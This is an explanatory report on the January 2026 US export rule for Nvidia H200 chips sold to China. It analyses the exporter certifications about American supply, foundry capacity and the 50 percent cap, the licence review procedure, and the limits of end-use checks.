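# Export licences for advanced AI chips: what regulators can assess about diverted manufacturing capacity

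## How AI chips are made and how export licences are reviewed

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022, BIS has extended these controls to the most powerful AI chips, mainly to limit China's access to them.

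In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its export licensing policy for a class of chips, the best known of which is the H200, designed by the American company Nvidia. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), here called the January 2026 rule, requires officials to review applications to sell these chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial as before. In return, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Whether anyone can check that certification depends on how the chips are made as much as on the law, because several companies help make each H200, and Nvidia, which applies for the licence, owns none of the main plants.

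### From design to finished accelerator

The H200 is an AI accelerator, a processor for the large parallel calculations that training and running AI models require. Designing a new generation of accelerator takes years and ends when the designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, which then makes the photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. These steps were completed long ago for the H200, because Nvidia built it around the same processor die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating) as its 2022 H100 and gave it larger and faster memory. A new order for H200s therefore starts with wafer processing.

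Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the foundry in this case, makes the dies on logic wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across, by laying down and etching dozens of patterned layers. Foundries sort their processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as "5-nanometre". The number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number means denser circuits. TSMC makes the H200 with a process from its 5-nanometre family. The H200's die is unusually large, so only about sixty fit on a wafer, and TSMC discards the faulty ones.

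A separate industry makes the memory. An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reach it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly beside the processor. HBM is a stack of memory dies with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The H200 uses six stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all the HBM in advanced accelerators. Designers test samples at length before accepting a memory maker's stacks in volume, so they cannot change supplier at short notice.

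Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one part. TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC mounts the processor die and the HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then fixes the assembly to a substrate that connects it to the rest of the computer. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, can do part of this work. After packaging, TSMC or an OSAT tests each part under load and removes those that fail. Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the working parts on boards and build the boards into servers.

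| Step | Who does it for an H200 | Who contracts with whom | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | In-house, with licensed design software | Years; already complete |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Nvidia orders wafers from TSMC | 3–4 months |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nvidia buys stacks for delivery to the packager | 5–6 months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, OSATs for some steps | Nvidia orders from TSMC or an OSAT | 1–2 months |
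| Final test | TSMC or an OSAT | Nvidia orders from the tester | Days to a few weeks |

The times are rounded industry norms. Makers seldom publish figures for a single product, and a queue at any step adds to the total time. Because the foundry and the memory makers can work in parallel, an H200 made from bare silicon takes about seven or eight months, or less if a memory maker already has stacks in stock. An exporter that sells finished H200s from a warehouse is using capacity that TSMC committed two or three quarters earlier, while one that places a new order will use capacity in the quarters ahead.

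### Who decides what the factories make

Designers reserve capacity by giving suppliers forecasts a year or more ahead, signing supply agreements and sometimes paying part of the price early. Foundries and memory makers want some assurance of demand before they build plants that cost billions of dollars. The supplier then sets aside a number of wafers per month, a volume of HBM or a share of its packaging lines. When customers want more than the supplier can make, it divides its output among them, based partly on contracts, customer size and price. Outsiders rarely see the terms.

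The design company also makes allocation decisions. Nvidia reserves capacity at TSMC and, within the limits of its contract and the node, can choose which of its own products to make with it. It also chooses which customers get finished chips first. An H200 for a Chinese buyer could therefore displace a chip for an American buyer because of a decision at either TSMC or Nvidia. If Nvidia made the decision, TSMC might notice only a change in the mix of orders.

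The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the looser policy only to exports to China from the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country for that test, under a presidential proclamation that took effect on the same day as the rule. Shipments to China directly from a third country still face the older, stricter policy.

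### One application, from filing to decision

The exporter, typically Nvidia for the H200, files the application with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) through an online system called SNAP-R. The application identifies the chips, their quantity and value, the buyer and the end user, and comes with supporting documents. BIS's *Part 750*, the portion of the US export regulations that governs how officials process applications, sets time limits that run from when BIS registers the application.

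BIS has nine days to check that the application is complete and correctly classified. In that time it can also decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a wider range of concerns, from missile technology to crime control. BIS controls advanced AI chips for reasons of regional stability, as Covington explained, so Defense and State have the most direct interest in an H200 case. The supply of chips to American customers is not a main concern of any of the three departments. Any of them may still raise it, but in practice the question probably falls to Commerce.

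The departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis, and BIS treats a department that does not respond as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. The next appeal, also due within five days, is to the Export Administration Review Board, which has 11 days to decide. A department then has five days to appeal to the President. BIS allows itself at most 90 days to resolve a case or send it to the President.

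An exporter can wait more than 90 days for a decision because the limit excludes time when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer questions or accept conditions, when officials are carrying out a pre-licence check on the foreign buyer, and when the government is seeking assurances from another government. BIS's average times are still well inside the limit, though they rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to figures that the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade association, took from the bureau's reports to Congress.

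Technology exporters report longer reviews than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 56 percent of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. The median was 210 days for firms that listed China as a primary market and 135 for the others. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers. They were reached through industry associations with a stake in licensing policy, and firms with grievances may have been more likely to reply. The official average covers everything BIS licenses, including firearms, so both sets of figures can be accurate, but the survey is probably the better guide for chip exporters.

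How much the other departments know when they make their recommendations depends a good deal on what BIS shares with them. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS works on applications in an unclassified database and sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a third system, which few officials elsewhere can access. Some officials told the auditors that they had recommended denial only to trigger the dispute process, because BIS then had to share more information. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five because they were redundant or irrelevant, and had imposed them in the other two. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.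 These gaps concerned information about buyers, which BIS has handled for decades. Data on wafer orders and packaging slots would be new to all the departments, and nothing in the audit suggests that it would be easier to share.

### Outcomes and review policies

BIS can approve an application, with or without conditions such as reporting on deliveries. It can also return the application without action, usually because the applicant has not fixed defects in it. If the exporter files again, the review period starts over. Before denying an application, BIS must send the applicant a letter giving its legal grounds and any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its position, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal. Denial is rare across the licensing system as a whole. In fiscal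 year 2023 BIS denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site.

A licence for goods covers a fixed quantity and dollar value, normally for four years, and BIS can revoke it without notice. BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it issues the licence. If the applicant made a false or misleading statement or hid a material fact, the licence is treated as void from the day it was issued. This matters for anyone who certifies that an export will take no capacity from American users.

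For advanced chips the decisive matter is often the review policy, the position from which officials start. BIS assigns the policy partly by performance, which it measures as total processing performance (TPP). The basic step in AI calculation is the multiply-accumulate operation: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP takes the trillions of such operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, doubles that number because each one combines a multiplication and an addition, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

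TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

Nvidia lists the H200's peak speed as about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which already counts multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. This is close to the 16,000 per chip implied by a TechCrunch estimate, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The two chips have the same TPP because they use the same die and TPP does not account for memory. BIS therefore set two ceilings in January 2026, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, only just under the TPP ceiling.

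Chips above either ceiling, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, remain under a presumption of denial when the buyer is in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses these applications unless there are exceptional reasons to approve them. Chips below both ceilings qualify for case-by-case review if the exporter supplies the required certifications. Officials weigh each of these applications with no starting presumption, and may approve all or part of it, or refuse it. Exporters mostly don't apply under a presumption of denial, so BIS expected the change to case-by-case review to bring about 100 more applications a year. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, cites documents released by a congressional committee. They show that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000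 chips it requested, while its rival Tencent was approved for all 150,000.

Case-by-case review also lets senior officials direct how applications are handled. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. By contrast, several respondents to the CSIS survey complained that applications for China seemed to stall at the final stage until BIS's leadership settled its policy.

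Officials and exporters use "diversion" for two different events. End-use diversion happens when an exported chip reaches a user, place or purpose that the licence does not allow. For example, a Chinese retailer with a licence for 1,000 H200s might pass them on to a military laboratory. Capacity diversion happens earlier, in the factory. For example, TSMC might make the retailer's H200s on wafers that would otherwise have become chips for an American cloud company.

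## What the January 2026 rule asks exporters to certify

BIS covered both kinds of diversion in a single certification, which the exporter submits with the licence application. Its contents are set out in paragraph (dd)(1) of supplement no. 2 to part 748 of the export regulations, a supplement that lists extra filing requirements for particular kinds of goods. The paragraph sets nine conditions that an exporter must meet to get case-by-case review of H200 sales to China or Macau. If the exporter neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before export, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

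The first three conditions concern supply. The other six concern the buyer and the chips, and are closer to what BIS has always looked at. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that restricted parties will have no part in the deal and no remote access. It must give BIS a description of the buyer's customer screening and physical security, and a list of intended cloud users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Finally, the independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' speed and memory are no higher than the application states, though its tests cannot show who would otherwise have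 received the wafers.

These conditions apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An H200 sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia remains under a presumption of denial, and if BIS approved one, paragraph (dd) would not require the exporter to certify anything about supply. Paragraph (dd) also requires no certification for H200s sold to German or Saudi companies, although those chips use the same wafers and memory. The restriction to exports from the United States may have more to do with revenue than with supply. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that the 25 percent tariff may let the government take a share of the sales without breaking a legal ban on charging fees for export licences.

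### Units shipped to American customers

Under condition (i), the applicant reports how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It also gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power consumption and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with the rest of the system). If any specification has changed since launch, the applicant must explain why.

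This is the most concrete of the supply conditions, though the count still takes some judgement. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so it may depend on their records to know where a chip ended up. A chip that an American cloud company installs in Ireland should not count, because its end use is abroad. Condition (i) covers the number of H200s American customers have received since launch but not the number of unfilled orders, which would bear more directly on whether an export causes delay.

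### No delay to American orders

Condition (ii) contains two promises. First, the applicant must certify, with "necessary supporting data", that the United States has enough of the product, such that the applicant will not fill an export order if doing so would delay existing or new American orders for any of its advanced chips.

BIS worded the certification differently in the preamble, the explanatory text that it prints ahead of a rule. In the preamble, the applicant certifies that the export "would not result in any delay", which is a prediction. In the regulation, the applicant undertakes to hold back the export if it would cause a delay. The undertaking takes precedence because the regulation is the law and the preamble only helps to interpret it. The undertaking is also more useful, since a licence normally lasts four years and no exporter can predict its American orders that far ahead.

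The promise covers all of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits", not just the H200. For processors, the export regulations define that term to include everything made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Nvidia therefore could not satisfy the condition merely by showing that it had surplus H200s that American customers no longer wanted. It would also have to avoid delaying an American order for its newer Blackwell chips. This is probably the strongest part of the supply conditions, because it covers cases in which exporting an older chip displaces a newer one.

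The clause has limits, though, most obviously because of the word "its". It doesn't cover a late delivery by AMD to an American customer, even if Nvidia's exports caused the delay. If the applicant were a distributor rather than the chip's designer, "its" products might be only those the distributor sells. The clause also protects only customers who have placed orders. When supply is short, a designer may tell smaller customers not to order, and the clause would not protect an American start-up turned away like this.

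The harder problem is the phrase "taking into account normal lead times", which BIS did not define. Suppose a new accelerator takes eight months to make, but Nvidia has a queue and quotes American customers twelve. Nvidia then accepts a Chinese order for H200s that takes some of the same packaging slots, and it quotes the next American customer fourteen months. If fourteen months is now normal, a customer who receives the chips in the fourteenth month has had no delay. Measured against the earlier quote, the delay is two months. Measured against manufacturing time alone, it is six months, four of which predate the Chinese order, and officials would have to work out how much of the delay the export caused.

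BIS specified neither a baseline date nor a method for measuring delays. The threshold is strict, since "any delay" is enough, but it is of little use without an agreed starting point. An applicant could solve the problem by stating its lead times as of a fixed date before the Chinese order and then reporting changes, but paragraph (dd) does not require this. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the supply constraints as subjective and easy to subvert, and the wording on lead times, at least, supports that description.

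### No diversion of foundry capacity

In the second part of condition (ii), the exporter certifies that making the export chips will not divert "global foundry capacity" that foundries would otherwise have used to make chips of a similar or more advanced node for end users in the United States.

This promise is wider than the first because it protects all end users in the United States, whoever designed their chips. If an H200 for a Chinese buyer takes a wafer that AMD or Google would have used for an American data centre, the clause applies. It can also cover chips that aren't for AI. Read literally, it covers an American consumer's phone processor, which is also an integrated circuit, if that processor is made on a similar enough node.

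The applicant is therefore certifying something about other companies' business. Nvidia knows what it has ordered from TSMC, but not what AMD has ordered, or what AMD asked for and failed to get. It could ask TSMC for an assurance, but paragraph (dd) does not require TSMC to give one. An applicant would probably certify from its own purchase records and a general knowledge of the market, and BIS would decide whether that is enough.

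What exporters must certify depends on what "diverted" means. On a narrow reading, diversion happens only when TSMC or Nvidia reassigns wafers from an American-bound chip to an export chip, so an exporter that had reserved wafers for China from the start would have diverted nothing. On a wide reading, diversion happens whenever the production lines are full and an American buyer would have taken the output. The words "would otherwise be used" support the wide reading, because they require a comparison with what would have happened without the export. The word "diverted" supports the narrow reading, since it suggests that the capacity already had a destination.

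Whether anyone can honestly sign depends largely on which of the two readings applies. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the condition "seems impossible to credibly meet" while critical parts of the supply chain are oversubscribed. It cited a statement by TSMC's chief executive that the company's advanced-node capacity was about three times short of demand. This objection is persuasive if "diverted" has its wide meaning. Under the narrow meaning, an exporter with its own reserved wafers could sign without much difficulty, and American customers would be no better protected.

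BIS worded the condition a third way in the press release announcing the policy, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which says applicants must show that exports "will not reduce global semiconductor production capacity currently available to U.S. customers". "Production capacity" is broader than "foundry capacity" and would naturally include memory plants and packaging lines. "Currently available" seems to exclude capacity that opens later, so an exporter could use a new plant without breaching the condition. The press release has no legal force, but it suggests that officials had more than wafer production in mind.

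The rule also does not define "similar node". The clause clearly covers a displaced 3-nanometre chip, which is "more advanced" than the H200. Whether a 7-nanometre chip is "similar" is debatable, and because node names do not correspond to any measurement, BIS would need some other test.

The clause also constrains exporters more when the chips have yet to be made. An exporter selling finished H200s from a warehouse promises that capacity "will not be diverted" to produce them, but their production is already over. The exporter can easily keep that promise even if making the chips displaced an American order nine months earlier.

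Neither HBM nor advanced packaging appears in condition (ii). TSMC is a foundry and also runs the main packaging lines, so an official could argue that its packaging is "foundry capacity". The argument is weaker when an outside firm such as ASE or Amkor does the packaging, and it hardly applies to the memory plants of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The no-delay promise closes part of this gap because it covers delays caused by a shortage of any input, but it applies only to the applicant's own customers. The table applies the two promises to some cases where a Chinese order for H200s uses up a scarce input.

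| What the Chinese order uses up, and who loses | No-delay promise | Foundry promise |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC wafers; Nvidia delivers an American customer's Blackwells late | Broken | Broken on the wide reading of "diverted" |
| HBM; Nvidia delivers an American customer's Blackwells late | Broken | Not broken |
| TSMC wafers; AMD makes fewer chips for American customers | Not broken | Broken on the wide reading |
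| TSMC packaging slots; AMD makes fewer chips for American customers | Not broken | Broken only if packaging is "foundry capacity" |
| HBM; AMD makes fewer chips for American customers | Not broken | Not broken |
| TSMC wafers; Nvidia delivers a Japanese customer's chips late | Not broken | Not broken |

The fifth case matters most in practice, because memory was among the scarcest inputs when BIS issued the rule. The sixth is a policy choice rather than a drafting gap. CNAS pointed out that the United States was also promoting AI exports to allies, who would compete with the Chinese buyers for the same parts.

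### The 50 percent cap

Condition (iii) is the only supply condition with a number in it. The applicant must supply evidence that exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. In the preamble BIS described this as a limit on shipments. In the regulation it is a limit on aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned:

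TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for use in the United States

The American side of the sum runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

The two versions give the same answer if a chip model's specifications stay fixed, because the TPP per chip cancels out. They differ if the specifications change. CNAS estimates that 1.7 million H200s were shipped in the United States. At the 15,832 TPP per chip given in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), half of that total is about 13.5 billion TPP, or 850,000 standard H200s. If Nvidia cut the chip's TPP to 12,000 for the Chinese market, and BIS accepted it as the same product, the same 13.5 billion would allow about 1.12 million chips. The exporter would stay within the cap but need nearly a third more wafers and memory than under a limit on shipments,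 which would have held it to 850,000 chips.

The text of condition (iii) suggests that an applicant may not combine several models in one calculation. It compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which it identifies by memory bandwidth and memory capacity as well as TPP. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP but differ in memory, so they count as separate products. The preamble and CNAS also treat the cap as applying to each product separately. American customers bought so many H100s that including them would roughly double the number of H200s Nvidia could export. ArentFox Schiff's summary omits the word "same", which might lead readers to think that sales of every AI chip in the United States count.

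Nvidia does not publish how many H200s it has sold in the United States, so all public figures for the cap are estimates. CNAS calculated the most widely used estimate in four steps.

1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. Since the H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, Egan and Sanders judged that about 2 million of these were H200s.
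2. They assumed that 85 percent went to American users. Epoch had put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74.4 percent in early 2025 and the share of all other countries except China at 11.5 percent.
3. Multiplying gives 1.7 million H200s in the United States, and half of that is 850,000.
4. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that they expected the government to license, had sold the equivalent of 97,000 H200s worldwide. Treated in the same way, it adds about 41,000, for a total of roughly 890,000.

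The two shares in the second step actually give 86.6 percent, not 85, which raises the total to about 908,000. Rounding alone therefore explains the difference between 890,000 and the "900,000" that other analysts quote. IAPS took its 900,000 from CNAS and then estimated that the cap would at first rise by 150,000 chips a quarter as American customers bought more. One quarter at that pace brings the total to just over one million, which is the most likely source of the higher figure. That rise would require American sales of 300,000 chips a quarter. IAPS based its rate on Nvidia's production in 2024, but Epoch's data show that sales of this generation of chips peaked around the end of that year and then dropped sharply. CNAS's assumption that the total has levelled off looks better supported, so a figure near 900,000 is more reasonable for early 2026.

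| Case | Allowance for China, in H200 equivalents |
|---|---|
| H200 only | 850,000 |
| H200 and MI325X | about 890,000 |
| The same, with the unrounded American share | about 908,000 |
| 900,000 plus one quarter of growth at IAPS's rate | about 1,050,000 |
| Every chip newly eligible under the rule, including the H100 | 2.3 million |

These figures are rough because the split between H100s and H200s is a judgement based on timing, and the American share comes from data on where large AI computers were located in early 2025, not from H200 sales. If H200 sales were actually 1.5 million, the allowance for that chip would fall to about 640,000. If 75 percent of the chips had gone to American users instead of 85 percent, the combined allowance would fall by about 105,000. Under condition (i), BIS can replace all of these guesses with the applicant's own count, which outside analysts cannot do.

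Even at the high end, the cap can limit exports. Alibaba alone asked for roughly 950,000 chips, according to the congressional documents described above, which is more than CNAS's estimate for the whole of China. It is less clear how BIS would divide the allowance among exporters. The regulation counts chips "exported to China or Macau", but does not limit the count to the applicant's own exports or give a start date. The natural reading is that all licensed exports of the model count together. An exporter that was not the only seller would then need to know how many chips the others had shipped, and only BIS could tell it. The American total is fixed on the date of each application, so an exporter that files later can count any American sales made since.

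The cap has almost no value as a measure of current manufacturing capacity. American customers bought most of their H200s in 2024 and early 2025. Those sales entitle Nvidia to export about 850,000 chips whether the factories are now idle or full, and whether it ships the chips over four years or orders them all in one quarter. Filling that single-quarter order would take 5.1 million HBM stacks and, at sixty dies a wafer, more than 14,000 wafers even if every die worked. The 50 percent formula does not include the data needed to calculate how many American-bound chips this would displace.

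The cap can also block an export that would displace no other production. AMD's allowance for the MI325X is only about 31,000 actual chips, and it would be the same if TSMC had idle production lines. A chip made solely for the Chinese market would have no allowance, because the cap is half of US volume. The cap makes more sense for another aim BIS gave in the preamble, keeping China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, because it limits the running total of exports.

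### The date of the certificate and the work behind it

An exporter can qualify for case-by-case review without submitting the certificate with its application if it commits to submit it later. It must then file the certificate through the SNAP-R system before the chips leave the country. Officials could therefore recommend approval before seeing the evidence on lead times and foundry capacity. Some of the data should come sooner, because the applicant must report its American shipments "at the time of the license application", and the cap is calculated up to the same date. BIS can also withhold approval until it receives the rest.

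A supply certificate made shortly before export is likely to be more accurate than one made at application, because lead times can change considerably in the intervening months. But paragraph (dd) does not clearly require a new certificate for each shipment under a licence. The laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before any export, while the supply certificate relates to the application as a whole. For shipments in the third or fourth year of a licence, officials would mostly rely on the exporter's original undertaking to hold back exports that cause delay.

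Federal agencies must estimate how long the public spends on the forms they require, and BIS's estimate for this rule gives some idea of how much evidence it expected. BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications a year would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That is less than the 29.7 minutes it allows for an ordinary licence application, and BIS did not explain the difference. It expected a further "minimal" increase for reporting laboratory results, but gave no separate figure for supply data. Seventeen minutes is too short to reconcile American orders across a whole product range with the foundry's delivery schedule, though it may be enough to sign a statement.

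Practitioners expected applications to take more work than BIS estimated. ArentFox Schiff warned that just collecting the information would be burdensome, and predicted licences for "any exporters with the courage and wherewithal to apply". The cost is unlikely to deter a large seller. IAPS calculated that the 25 percent charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies chip sales of up to about $27 billion. With sales on that scale, Nvidia could afford to compile a detailed file on its orders and suppliers. The greater concern is that BIS's low estimate may mean it did not intend to ask for such a file.

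In paragraph (dd)(1), BIS states that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any methods it considers appropriate. It does not identify those elements, so it could check only the ones that are easiest to confirm, such as unit counts and laboratory results. Confirming the certification about foundry capacity would require information from TSMC and Nvidia's competitors, which critics doubt BIS can get.

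BIS issued the policy as a final rule on 15 January 2026 without a public comment period, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. Companies such as foundries and rival chip designers therefore had no formal chance, before it took effect, to ask what "diverted" means or whose records would be used to decide whether capacity had been diverted.

### Changes since January

BIS does not appear to have changed paragraph (dd) since. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described guidance on a different matter, the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China but operating elsewhere. In November BIS published a much larger rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres.

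The November rule amends part 748, which contains paragraph (dd), but BIS's summary mentions no change to the supply conditions. Neither do the lists of main changes in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A likelier reason for the amendment is that the rule formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and that had added application procedures to the same part. An exporter preparing an H200 application would still need to check the amended text line by line.

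BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but only on the rule's revisions and additions, so a request to define "foundry capacity" would probably be out of scope. The rule places tighter duties on foundries and packaging companies, but these concern who designed a chip and where that designer has its headquarters. A foundry can comply with all of them without disclosing whose order it delayed to make room for another.

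## How a capacity review differs from an end-use check

BIS has looked for end-use diversion for decades. It has officers abroad, a rating system and watch lists for this, and the January 2026 conditions on buyers build on that experience. BIS has nothing similar for the conditions on supply. Its officers abroad could not simply take on that work, because they inspect chips after delivery, and by then any diversion of capacity is over.

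### How an end-use check works

Officials start by checking the buyer, any middlemen and the end user against several government lists. The Entity List contains foreign organisations that can receive controlled American goods only under a licence, which BIS often refuses. The Unverified List contains companies that BIS has tried and failed to confirm as genuine. Exporters must also do their own screening and follow up warning signs, such as a small trading company that orders servers but has no data centre to put them in.

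If officials still have doubts, they can send an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, to visit the buyer before they decide on the licence. This pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is what it claims to be. For a post-shipment verification, BIS specialists choose cases from shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports, and an officer visits the end user after the goods arrive to confirm that they are there and being used as permitted.

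The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) defines the three ratings that the specialist can propose. "Favorable" means that the end user is complying fully. "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a breach, such as goods in the wrong hands. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the end user would not cooperate or nobody could find the goods. Under BIS guidance, specialists should put a company rated "Unfavorable" or "Unverified" on a watch list, so that it gets closer scrutiny the next time it appears in an application. They should also open an investigative lead if the rating is "Unfavorable".

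An officer visiting a data centre can count its H200s but cannot see who is using them remotely. If the owner rents the chips out, BIS depends on the owner's know-your-customer records, which document its checks on clients' identities. The January 2026 rule does not require the exporter to file those records, which stay with the data centre.

American officers have no legal powers in other countries, so they need the host government's consent to carry out a check. In China, Ministry of Commerce officials arrange and attend the visits. When a government blocks a check, BIS can penalise the company. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS starts moving a company to the Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60. Companies that depend on American parts therefore have a strong reason to press their government to allow checks.

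### How many checks BIS carries out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it carried out a pre-licence check for roughly one application in 565.

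Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks. A 2025 House bill, summarised on congress.wiki (2025), put the number of these officers abroad at 11 and proposed a five-year programme to place at least 20 at American embassies and consulates. If there were still 11 throughout fiscal 2025, they averaged nearly 150 checks each. Other Commerce staff have done some of the remaining checks. In a separate audit of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS had given no guidance to the staff it borrowed from the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, so BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial.

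According to the inspector general, whose figures for China and Hong Kong end at fiscal year 2024, BIS approved 84 post-shipment verifications there in each of fiscal years 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. That is 642 checks for about 9.3 million exports, or roughly seven per 100,000. The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most American exports to China need no licence and BIS has little reason to check them. The auditors did not calculate a ratio for licensed goods alone.

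Of the 642 approved verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system months or years later. Nobody had made the check for 23 of those, which covered small orders worth $1.75 million altogether. Specialists had left the other 76 open past the deadlines of five or ten days, half of them for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not put 13 Chinese parties with bad ratings on its watch list and had not opened investigative leads in five cases. The system cannot alert supervisors to overdue cases, so they have to open each record by hand. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks were only one part of its enforcement.

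Much less is public about how freely officers can work in China. The jump to 238 checks in fiscal 2023 came just after BIS adopted the 60-day policy, and as China was lifting its pandemic restrictions, so access probably improved. But the auditors counted approved checks, not completed visits, and did not break them down by rating. Even a steady flow of visits would leave gaps, because an officer sees only one building on one day. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that Chinese buyers can move chips after import and hide the real user behind shell companies.

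Nvidia has developed software that can report what country a chip is in, which might help officers decide where to look. But it appears to work only on Blackwell-generation chips, so it would not help with the H200.

### The two reviews compared

| | End-use check | Capacity review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is this chip, and who is using it? | What would factories have made for American users without this order? |
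| Object examined | Chips, premises, the buyer and its customers | Orders, production schedules and lead times |
| Time of the harm | After export | Before export, when a company commits wafers or other inputs |
| Who holds the evidence | Buyers, data-centre operators, shippers | Chip designers, foundries, memory makers, packagers |
| Typical violation | Missing chips or a barred user | An American order that arrives late or never |
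| Remedy left | Revoke the licence, list the buyer, prosecute | Stop later shipments, penalise a false certification |

In an end-use check, an officer can confirm where exported chips are, for example by finding 1,000 H200s in the right racks. A capacity reviewer has to compare what TSMC made with an estimate of what it would have made without the exports, which no inspection can confirm. Two careful reviewers with the same documents could reach different estimates. They would disagree partly about facts, such as how many wafers Nvidia ordered, and partly about judgements, such as whether AMD would have taken those wafers if Nvidia had not.

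BIS needs only a few hundred end-use checks a year in China because each one gives it a usable result about one buyer. Reviewing capacity one sale at a time makes much less sense. At about sixty dies a wafer, an order for 1,000 H200s takes at least 17 wafers, a tiny share of TSMC's monthly output, and no American customer could trace a delay to it. The 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the cap would allow take more than 14,000 wafers. Reviewers could therefore find no measurable harm in any single application and still approve a large total loss of capacity. BIS decides licences one by one, but a capacity review would need to consider together all the exports that compete for the same quarter's output.

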